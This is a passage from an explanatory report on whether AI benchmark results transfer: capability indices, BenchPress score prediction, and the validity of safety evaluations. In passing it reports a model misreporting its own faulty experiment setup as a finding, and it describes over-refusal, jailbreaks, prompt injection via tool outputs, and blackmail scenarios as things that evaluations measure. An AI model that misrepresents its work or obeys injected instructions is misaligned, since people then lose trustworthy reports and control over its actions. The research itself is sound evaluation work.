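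The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on its current scale. The column for model F gives the formula's results for F's index value.

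| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at 140 | At 144 (model F) | At 150 | Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 47% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 43% | 72% | about 13 |

If F's index value were wrong by three points, its expected score would change by about six points on WeirdML and 15 on ARC-AGI.

The difficulties are estimated from models that took more than one benchmark. Suppose a model scored 50% on benchmark P and 20% on benchmark Q, and both slopes are 1. By the formula, the model's capability equals P's difficulty and is 1.39 units below Q's, so Q is 1.39 units harder than P. Now suppose a second model took only P and scored 80%. Its capability is 1.39 units above P's difficulty, which is equal to Q's difficulty, so it should score 50% on Q. This is a small example of transfer, and it depends entirely on the first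 model having taken both benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to all their data at once, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that gave the smallest squared errors. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since those do little to connect the benchmarks to each other. The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

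Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives each model a 90% interval as well as a single value. It also estimates how widely scores scatter around the curve on each benchmark. It starts by assuming a standard deviation of about ten percentage points where the expected score is 50%, and the data can revise that assumption. A narrow interval for a model's index value therefore doesn't imply a narrow range for its score on any one test.

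The difficulty of new benchmarks is especially hard to estimate, because most models do badly on them at first and nearly all the scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard such benchmarks are. Someone who wants to skip a new, difficult test would therefore be relying on the least certain of these estimates.

### Predicting a result from outside the index

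A better test of a reference is whether it predicts results that weren't used to build it. Ho and colleagues tried this with the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR records how long people take on each of a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest for checking. They then did the same with single benchmarks in place of the index:

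| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Capability index | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath (about ten models) | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench | below 0 |

R² is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, so 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. A negative R² means guessing the average for every model would have worked better. Six of the single benchmarks predicted better than the index, but none had more than 13 models in common with METR's data. Ho and colleagues warn that very high R² values are easy to get with so few models. Another 20 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, which was too few to attempt a prediction.

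The fitted line predicts a time horizon of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes for a model with capability C. GPT-5 at its high setting has a capability of 2.65 on the paper's scale, which gives a time horizon of about three hours. If the models in the comparison are about as spread out in capability as the 17 that Ho and colleagues list, an R² of 0.85 implies that predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.8, and that the 95% range for GPT-5 is roughly one to nine hours.

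The R² of 0.85 also depends heavily on the wide range of models. According to Epoch AI, METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). If the models had half the spread in capability, the same line with the same errors would have an R² of about 0.59. At the time of the study, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the index. On the fitted line, that gap corresponds to a twofold difference in time horizon, barely more than the typical error. The index could therefore separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 with confidence, but not the third-best model from the eighth-best.

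The time horizon is also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, a straight-line fit between the index and the logarithm of the horizon is probably wrong in places, even for a model with no unusual strengths or weaknesses.

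### Errors that depend on the developer

Ho and colleagues also compared the scores in their data with those given by their formula. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the formula predicts scores, because its capability values were estimated partly from the same scores.

Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text with images. The pattern is consistent with the "Claudiness" dimension that Epoch AI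 found in much the same data.

The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no model had changed. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can inflate a model's value by optimising for particular benchmarks.

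We can use the index to check how well multiplying links predicts the correlation between two benchmarks. Epoch AI gives rank correlations between the index and its component benchmarks ranging from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Multiplying two links of 0.90 gives a predicted correlation of 0.81, but the median correlation between two benchmarks, measured directly, is 0.73. Taken at face value, the gap implies that the residuals of a typical pair correlate at about −0.4.

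Part of that arises because the index contains the benchmarks. Part may also come from comparing different groups of models, since two benchmarks usually have fewer models in common than either has with the index. The product would still have slightly overestimated the link between a typical pair. It would have been much less accurate if it used the median link to the index for a benchmark whose own link is 0.46.

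### BenchPress and the missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) address the problem more directly in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Their tool, BenchPress, uses a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It predicts any missing score for a model from that model's other scores.

They first collected scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. This gave them a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in only 7.6% of the cells. They then merged near-duplicates, since predicting a model's score from the same model at a slightly different setting would be too easy. Finally, they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The resulting table, from May 2026, has 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, and is 23.3% full.

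Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that this table is approximately "rank 2". In a table of exactly rank 2, each model and each benchmark can be given two numbers such that every score equals the model's first number times the benchmark's first, plus the model's second times the benchmark's second. One piece of evidence is that predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two numbers per model and benchmark, and got worse with more.

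The other is that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. This is less impressive than it sounds because those parts are small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13. Once each benchmark's average is subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain a good deal of the variation whatever the models' scores were.

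The first factor is general capability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction, although a column labelled "Safety" is among the five that contribute least. The second factor separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.5 on this factor, so it doesn't order models by strength.

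The prediction then takes five steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)). This stretches both ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90 to 95 counts for nearly twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60.
2. Rescale each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Make a first guess for each empty cell from the model's average and the benchmark's average.
4. Correct the guess with two factors. Starting from random values, hold the benchmarks' numbers fixed and find the models' numbers that best fit the known scores, then do the reverse, and keep alternating. A penalty on large values limits overfitting, and averaging over several random starts makes the result more stable.
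5. Undo the first two steps to get back to a percentage.

Before the last step, the prediction for model m on benchmark b is

$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x_m + \bar x_b - \bar x + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

The terms with bars are the averages for the model, the benchmark and the whole table. The u's are the model's two numbers, and the v's are the benchmark's. BenchPress therefore describes each model with three numbers, its average and two corrections, while Epoch AI's index uses one.

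### How accurate the predictions are

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos randomly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from all the other scores. The median error was 4.6 points. Of the 84 combinations of methods they tried, a few based on regression did about as well but left between 14% and 26% of the cells blank.

In a second test, which model developers are more likely to care about, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models. For each one, they took a table limited to data available before its release, added five of its own scores and predicted the others. The median error was 4.83 points, so predicting newly released models' scores was hardly any harder.

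The error depends somewhat on which five scores are used. The best set found was GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which lowered the median error to 3.93 points. A set restricted to cheaper benchmarks gave 4.55. The same table was used to choose the sets and measure their errors, so both figures may slightly understate the error for future models.

These errors are not much larger than the noise in the scores themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same model twice with identical prompts can change its score by one to three points, and that using different testing software can change it by more than five. Even rerunning the benchmark would therefore produce some of this error. BenchPress also preserves the order of models fairly well. With a margin of five points allowed on the true scores, it correctly ranked 92.1% of pairs of models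 on the same benchmark.

This evidence supports using a shared reference for a rough estimate. But the estimate comes from several scores, and its accuracy improves sharply as the first few are added. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index value. A single pass is much weaker evidence than either method uses, especially if it is reported without its score.

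Published scores may also make prediction look easier than it is. A test that hides known scores can use only those that somebody chose to publish. If developers tend to leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly, the missing scores will be lower than the ones used for testing, and the 4.6-point figure won't apply to them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented and that developers' own figures may be optimistic.

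### When to trust a prediction

The median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. Half of the errors are larger than 4.6 points, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians partly because a few large errors would dominate an average. Those large errors are the main concern in a decision about one model.

They therefore looked at what makes a score hard to predict. One factor is coverage, the number of scores the table contains for the model and for the benchmark. Others are whether the table includes similar models and related benchmarks, and the age of the models BenchPress learned from. Its predictions are less reliable for a model unlike any earlier one, or for a benchmark that few models have taken.

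Disagreement between prediction methods is another warning sign. If several predictors use the same known scores but give 45, 62 and 80 for a missing one, the answer depends on the choice of method. Closer predictions, such as 60, 62 and 61, at least avoid that problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos combine this disagreement with the other factors into a trust probability, which estimates how reliable each prediction is.

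They also attach a 90% prediction interval, using a technique called conformal calibration. The basic idea is to take predictions whose true scores are known, measure the errors, and make the intervals just wide enough to have contained 90% of the true scores. This works even when the errors don't follow a bell curve, as is the case here.

The 90% is an average over cases like the ones used for calibration, so the intervals could contain the true score 95% of the time for familiar models and much less often for unusual ones. They also come with no guarantee for kinds of tests that aren't in the table. In the running case, a private agent test with results for five models wouldn't have met BenchPress's minimum of eight, so there would be no calibrated interval for F's score on it.

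### Models that tie on the reference and differ elsewhere

Recent frontier models with similar index values can still differ on one type of benchmark. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index value of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra's value is 164 and Fable's is 167, which means Fable does as well on those benchmarks as a model with a general value of 167 would be expected to.

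The values move a little. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, still just behind Astra. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, which can shift a model's value even when its own scores haven't changed. A two-point gap is therefore too small to rely on.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on average. Their scores on the index were also nearly equal, so this result fits what the index would predict.

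In November, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* They were again roughly tied at the top of the index, but this time GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who had validated the inference in October and applied it to the new versions would have been badly wrong about at least one of them.

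The size of the gap is uncertain because there are so few tasks. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. On those assumptions, the 17-point gap is probably real, but its true size could easily be 10 or 25 points.

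Fable 5.2 doesn't lead on every test based on real work, either. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. They found it weak at software engineering, though, and Lee had found its predecessor weaker than Fable in that area. Two tests of professional work therefore rank the two models in opposite orders, and the models' tie on the index doesn't show which would score higher on a third.

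METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), raise a broader doubt about using tests that a computer can mark to predict performance on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

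But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article suggests one reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but less well where success is hard to define. If so, most of the benchmarks in an index have checkable answers that judgment tasks lack, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't help predict performance on those tasks.

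People have used the index to estimate METR time horizons for recent models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates, at an 80% success rate, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a factor of 33 equals about 25 index points, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The companies use messier tasks than METR does and measure success in their own ways, so the ratios are only rough. Even so, an estimate that is good enough for one set of software tasks can be far off for another kind of technical work.

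### From a predicted score to a pass

Suppose the agent test in the running case were as easy to predict as an ordinary capability benchmark. F's predicted score was 78, and the pass mark is 75. In BenchPress, the median absolute error for newly released models was 4.83 points. If errors followed a bell curve with that median, F would have about a two-in-three chance of passing, and we would need a predicted score of about 87 to be 95% confident. Large misses are more common than a bell curve implies, so the required score is probably higher.

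A predicted score can settle whether a model would pass when it is far from the passing score. If F's predicted score were 40 and the passing score were 75, running the test would rarely be worth the money, unless there was some reason to think F unusual. But developers and regulators most need the answer for models near the passing score, where a five-point error in the prediction can change the answer.

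Epoch AI's work tasks have an unusually demanding pass mark, since only a score of 100% means that the company would be happy to automate the task. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to passing, as the remaining items may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it reported this as a finding about the models' abilities.

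One model's results can differ even between closely related tasks. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the company now partly automates that step. The same model failed when asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style with many examples to follow, because it included too much information.

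## Do safety evaluations share enough for results to transfer?

The source and target in the running case are both safety evaluations, so the evidence that capability benchmarks predict one another fairly well only partly applies. In 2026, several groups measured how safety scores relate to each other, most using methods borrowed from psychology.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks on whether a test measures what its name suggests. Its scores should correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same thing (convergent validity), and less strongly with those of tests of different things (discriminant validity). A new anxiety questionnaire, for example, should agree with an established one more than with a vocabulary test. Two questionnaires may agree partly because both are questionnaires, so Campbell and Fiske also recommended measuring several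 traits with several methods each and comparing all the correlations.

Transfer depends especially on the first check. If two refusal tests rank models differently, passing one is poor evidence about passing the other, whichever reference benchmark is used.

### Agreement among tests of the same concept

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these checks to 56 benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy, based on what each one's designers said it measured. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models hardly differed from the median, and four on which the answer format distorted the rankings. They then computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of the remaining 48.

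Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same concept correlated consistently with one another. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content) did not, and many of their correlations were close to zero or negative. On this evidence, a pass on one bias benchmark may give no reason to expect a pass on another.

The answers to individual questions showed a similar difference. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted one statistical model with a single ability behind both benchmarks and another with a separate ability for each. They compared how well the two models predicted held-out answers using AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. For benchmarks with the same concept, allowing separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety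 benchmarks.

The largest gain, 0.062, was between refusal and over-refusal. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and a model does well by answering them. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones, so the two kinds of score are strongly inversely related. Passing a refusal test is therefore evidence that a model will do worse on an over-refusal test, although both count as safety evaluations.

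Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks, whether positively or negatively, than with each other. Scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour fell as capability rose.

A model's accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can depend on its reasoning as well as its bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings of models by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher for the reasoning benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.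 Anyone who treats it as evidence about another bias test is probably relying mostly on the model's reasoning.

These results don't show whether one safety test is still evidence about another once a capability index is known. Desai and colleagues compared raw rankings without removing the effect of general ability, which may influence many of them at once. They suggest that future work subtract what the main dimension of the scores predicts and correlate what is left.

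### How much of the agreement comes from the scoring

Campbell and Fiske's worry about method was justified. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate. The formats were multiple choice, free text that has to match a reference exactly, and free text graded by a language model. Both kinds of similarity predicted stronger correlations, but format had a larger coefficient (0.275) than concept (0.138). When they grouped the formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted correlation.

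In the bias benchmarks, BBQ's gender questions agreed better with its own race questions than with gender questions from other benchmarks. If a model has a general gender bias, the opposite should be true.

The correlation between two safety tests may depend on how the answers are graded. In the running example, a language model might grade the chat test while fixed rules score the agent test. A correlation measured between two chat tests with the same grader would then be a poor guide to the correlation between the chat and agent tests.

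### Five benchmarks with a common source

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, come closest to testing whether results transfer between evaluations that share a reference. They chose five benchmarks of harmful requests whose categories all derive from the usage policies of major AI providers. The shared reference is a set of documents, not a third score, but it invites the same reasoning, that if two tests implement the same rules on fraud or privacy, passing one should be evidence about the other.

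Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a scale. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each model responded to each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that same response, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring.

Those differences were large. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, and it flagged 97% of the responses to that benchmark's own prompts. The other four scorers flagged about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses. With a pass mark of at most 20% unsafe, the average model would pass under one scorer and fail under the other four, which a correlation wouldn't reveal.

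A model's unsafe rate typically had a standard deviation of 0.155 when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the scorer and kept the prompts, and 0.099 when they changed the prompts and kept the scorer. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive.

The rankings were stable at the ends and unstable in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose makers had removed their ability to refuse were always among the four least safe. But a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the version, and two others, one for medicine and one for finance, moved across six. A model that complies with everything can be identified without results from another benchmark. Models in the middle are harder to judge, and for them the results from one benchmark were the least reliable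 guide to another.

For ten categories of harm, one study compared the average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings for the same category with the average correlation between a single benchmark's rankings for different categories. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the first correlation should be higher.

| Category of harm | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
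|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only the first four categories meet the standard, three of them by less than 0.01. For fraud, though, the agreement is strong enough to be useful. If both pass marks were at the median and the scores were roughly normal, a little over 80% of the models that passed one benchmark's fraud prompts would pass another's. For privacy, the figure would be about 60%, compared with 50% by chance.

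The privacy result is surprising because the benchmarks share both a label and a source. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that divided the scorers most, they found many borderline requests, such as one asking how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers counted any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others required step-by-step detail. Scorers seem less likely to disagree in this way about fraud.

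These figures are exploratory, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell say, and the choice of models probably inflates them. Three of the 13 models had refusal removed, so they are bound to do badly on any test of this kind. Such extreme cases raise a correlation, so agreement on fraud among ordinary commercial models may well be lower than 0.84.

### Putting the same model in different software

Even on a single benchmark, a bare model's score may not hold when the same model runs inside an agent. The software around the model, called a scaffold, may let it call tools, ask a second copy to criticise a draft, or split a question into parts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, each with direct prompting and with three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses.

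Two of the scaffolds, one with simple tools and one with a critic, each lowered the average safety rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. In map-reduce, the model breaks a question into smaller ones, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. When the original question was multiple-choice, the calls that answered the smaller questions often didn't include its answer options, so part of the drop may come from the change in question format.

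A test's format can have a large effect on its results. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. Without them, measured safety was 4.8 points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 with answer options to Claude Opus 4.6 without them. The two formats used different scoring methods, so these gaps don't show that the models' underlying behaviour changed.

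Some individual models changed much more than the averages. With the map-reduce scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy test and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Anyone who predicted one model's change from the other's would have been wrong by more than 35 points.

Gringras also estimated a generalizability coefficient, written G. Suppose we average each model's safety rate over the four benchmarks and four configurations. Some of the differences between these averages are stable and would appear again with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The rest depend on which ones we happened to choose. G is the stable share:

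$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{choice}}}$$

G is also roughly the correlation we should expect between the models' current averages and their averages on a newly drawn set of four similar benchmarks and four configurations. It therefore directly measures how well safety results transfer from one collection of tests to another.

The estimate of G was 0.25. The stable variance was about 0.00069, so the models' true averages differ by a standard deviation of only 2.6 points. A G of 0.25 implies that the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds errors of about 4.5 points. Most of the random variation came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and badly on another. Averaging over more tests would help, but Gringras projects a G of only 0.51 even with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. For transfer from one benchmark to another, G would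 be lower than 0.25 because there would be no averaging.

However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88. At 0, a good average on one set of tests would be no evidence about another set. At 0.88, about 84% of the models above the median on one set would be above it on the other, which is good enough for many purposes. The interval is this wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falling to 0.00 if the responses that Gringras excluded are put back.

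So the result of 0.25 doesn't rule out that safety scores transfer well. But anyone relying on a single average safety score needs evidence that it is stable, and an interval that includes zero doesn't provide any.

### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

A capability index is the most readily available reference for a transfer, because so many models have a value on one. Whether it is suitable depends on how safety scores relate to capability, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured before the recent studies. They took 12 capability benchmarks, extracted the single dimension along which models differed most, and used each model's position on it as a capability score. For 26 chat models, this dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then computed the Spearman correlation of the capability score with a range of safety benchmarks, all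 arranged so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, where the passage settles the answer | Picks the answer the passage supports | 0.77 |
| BBQ, where it doesn't | Declines to guess from a stereotype | −0.37 |
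| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hardly distinguishable from capability tests. The paper's title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

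They suggest that benchmarks that test moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability, while those that test behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

Suppose someone uses the capability score as the reference for a transfer from ETHICS to TruthfulQA. The product of the two links is 0.67, so a model that passes ETHICS will usually do well on TruthfulQA. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the ability that both tests measure. A capable model knows which answer the designers of ETHICS consider moral and which popular beliefs are false, but it could still mislead its users.

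Anything distinctive about a model's safety, such as training to decline certain requests, shows up in the residuals, the parts of the evaluation scores that capability doesn't predict. The evaluations' correlations with a capability benchmark leave those parts unknown. A strong correlation with capability therefore supports transfer between two evaluations only to the extent that they aren't specifically about safety.

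If one link is positive and the other negative, and both are strong enough, passing one evaluation is evidence of a worse result on the other. ETHICS and the sycophancy test have links of 0.82 and −0.67, so their correlation with each other must be between −0.97 and −0.13. Among those 26 models, passing ETHICS was a reason to expect more sycophancy. The two halves of BBQ have links of 0.77 and −0.37, so their correlation with each other can't exceed 0.31, even though they belong to the same benchmark.

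Two other bias benchmarks had correlations with capability of 0.29 and 0.33. The product of these is less than 0.1, so using capability as the reference gives almost no support for transferring a result from one benchmark to the other.

These correlations come from models that are now old, the strongest of them from the generation of Llama 3 70B. Later measurements show that such correlations depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between a capability score and how reliably models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and −0.16 after the group was extended to 40 models.

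### Holding capability fixed

Wang and colleagues also asked whether one safety score for agents can stand in for another, a question Desai and colleagues had left for future work. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks, three of which had enough results to compare. AgentHarm measures how far an agent gets with harmful tasks. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material its tools return. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe.

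The three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89, but it resisted only 32% of the attacks in InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well partly because it fails at the tasks. In the published scores, the rank correlation between AgentHarm and InjecAgent is about −0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with 18 models.

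An early comparison of seven models seemed to show a trade-off, because AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64 with the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognised. The correlation was 0.02 when the comparison covered 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

They then compared the three benchmarks with a separate chat test that gave models forbidden requests wrapped in three published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. To estimate the residual correlation with capability held fixed, they ranked the models on each test, removed the part of each ranking that an average of two knowledge benchmarks predicted, and correlated what remained.

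| Agent benchmark | Correlation with the jailbreak test, capability held fixed |
|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.72 |
| InjecAgent | 0.21 |
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.11 |

The first figure is the best evidence available for transfer in the running case, because both compare harmful compliance in chat with harmful compliance as an agent. Among models of similar capability, those that resisted jailbreaks in chat were clearly less likely to carry out harmful tasks with tools. Here, a good result on the chat test is evidence of a good result on the agent test beyond what capability alone would predict.

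The jailbreak test and AgentHarm agree because they measure nearly the same thing. Using capability as the reference would not have revealed this. Capability had a correlation of only 0.08 with the jailbreak test and, if we use the published scores on GPQA, one of the two knowledge benchmarks, about 0.12 with AgentHarm. The product of these correlations is about 0.01, which would suggest that the two tests are unrelated.

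This makes the strong links we invented for model F look unrealistic. If real links are closer to 0.1 than to 0.9, F's index value provides almost no evidence about its agent score, and only the direct relation between chat refusal and agent behaviour could justify crediting F.

That relation is still uncertain. The 0.72 correlation comes from 19 models made by eight organisations, and its 95% interval, which allows for similarities among models from the same organisation, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. If scores are normally distributed and the pass marks are set at the medians, anywhere from 55% to 92% of the models that pass the chat test could also pass the agent test. Two models couldn't complete the tool-using tasks, and if both had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm, the interval would include zero. When the chat test used one jailbreak instead of three, half of the models refused every request and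 the correlation fell to 0.50. A demanding developer's chat test may have the same problem if most good models score close to 100%.

### Safety may have many dimensions

Safety tests can be good even when their results show little agreement. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, that needn't correlate with one another. A heart rate measurement can be valid without predicting muscle tone. Similarly, a model could protect private data but still flatter users, so accurate tests of privacy and flattery would disagree.

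*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls validation of safety benchmarks against each other "ill-posed" because the benchmarks target different harms. For example, a model may reliably refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a web page.

Capability benchmarks seem to be different. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models on six of them. A general ability plus a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark described the answers about as well as any structure they tried. Once a model's general ability is known, then, its score on one benchmark should add little to a prediction of its score on another. They also found groups of questions that remained related, but the description is accurate enough to explain why predictions among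 capability benchmarks work fairly well.

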